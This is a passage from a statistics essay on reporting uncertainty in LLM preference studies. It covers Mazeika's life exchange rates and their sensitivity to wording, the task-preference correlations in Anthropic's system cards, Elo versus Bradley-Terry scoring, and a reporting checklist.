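| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |

Under both wordings, Muslim lives ranked above atheist lives and atheist lives above Christian ones, and Nigeria ranked above Japan and Japan above the United States. But the preference for atheist over Christian lives shrank by 81% on the log scale, a change that comparing only the rankings would miss.

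Mazeika replied that the prompts deliberately ask about the states of the world implied by a piece of news, relative to a baseline. Prompts in which one group explicitly lives and the other dies describe different states, so the utilities need not match. This is plausible, because news that an American has survived malaria also implies that an American caught it, which is unusual and bad. A model could therefore rate it below similar news from Nigeria without valuing the American less. But the researcher used the same example to argue that the original exchange rates then don't measure the value of a life, although the paper's discussion of biased valuations suggests they do.

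Mazeika also argued that the terminal-illness question already implies that only one group is saved. This is hard to reconcile with the first reply, because spelling out the trade-off should have changed little if the original wording already conveyed it.

An interval from either wording alone would not have shown this disagreement. Mazeika reported nearly identical exchange rates across repeated runs, so an interval based on completions would probably be narrow. If ln R had a standard error of 0.1 under each wording, the intervals would be 4.8 to 7.2 and 1.2 to 1.7. More completions would narrow both intervals but leave the difference between the two estimates unchanged.

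If the two prompts are different questions, each exchange rate needs its own interval and a label naming the question. If they are two wordings of one question, the interval has to include the variation between wordings, but two are far too few to estimate it. A t interval from these two values of ln R would run from about 0.0003 to 27,000 Christian lives per atheist life, so it is more useful to report both exchange rates side by side. Trhlik and colleagues found that context matters too, and Mazeika said that letting the model reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

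### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports its models' task preferences in *system cards*, the documents it publishes with new models. The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, appeared in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card's welfare assessment "contained few surprises".

For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs. The summary *Task Preferences* reports that a task's judged helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the strongest predictors of preference across all the models tested. Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model with a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, meaning it tended to prefer complex tasks with room for independent exploration.

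If the test treats 3,600 tasks as independent, any correlation above about 0.033 is significant, even though a correlation of that size explains only 0.1% of the variance. Nor does being the first model to pass this threshold show that it differs from earlier models. If an earlier model had a correlation of 0.030 and a new one had 0.036, only the new one would pass, but the difference could easily be noise. An interval for the difference, using the same redrawn tasks for both models, would show whether noise could explain it.

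Errors in the utilities also pull correlations towards zero, which makes the sizes of correlations hard to compare across models. Suppose two models have the same true correlation of 0.5 with difficulty. If 36% of the variance in one model's fitted utilities is estimation error, its observed correlation will be about 0.4. The preferences of the model with more precise utilities would then appear to depend more on difficulty. Readers therefore need the number of comparisons per task for each model.

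The uncertainty also depends on the scoring method. *do llms have stable preferences* reports that Anthropic used Elo scores for Claude 4, and replaces them with a Bradley-Terry fit. Elo in its original form updates the scores after each comparison, and Chatzi and colleagues note that later comparisons count for more. The result therefore depends on the order of the comparisons, and more data doesn't remove the noise. With a common step size of 32 points and evenly matched opponents of known strength, a score keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 53 points. A Bradley-Terry fit to all the comparisons at once avoids this problem and can still be shown in Elo points.

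### A reporting checklist

A short table can give readers what they need to interpret an interval. For the invented comparison of X and Y, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Target | Utility of X minus utility of Y, from choices pooled over a population of wordings in one context |
| Resampling unit | Whole wordings, each with all its completions |
| Counts | 2 options, 1 pair, 10 wordings, 10 completions per wording (5 in each order), no invalid answers |
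| Scale | Bradley-Terry log-odds; 1.39 means that the model picks X 80% of the time |
| Settings | Model version, dates, temperature, system prompt, answer format, whether the model reasons first |
| Interval within the ten wordings | 1.39 ± 0.37 |
| Interval across wordings | 1.39 ± 1.33, using the t distribution |

The dates matter because the service that runs a model can change the model's behaviour from one moment to the next. In the independent rerun, GPT-4o-mini chose between saving a life and receiving $30. For the same prompt, its probabilities sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10, and they tended to stay at one split for several calls in a row. Mazeika did not see this in the same model. Spreading the calls for each wording over several sessions would reveal these shifts and stop a single session from determining the result.

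A study with many options should report how it chose the pairs and how many comparisons included each option. If it ranks the options, it should specify whether the rank ranges are marginal or simultaneous. For exchange rates, it should give the amounts compared, the interval calculated on the log scale and any goods it excluded.

The most useful addition is a file showing how many times the model chose each option, broken down by pair, wording, context and order. Readers who want an interval for a different quantity can then calculate it without querying the model again.
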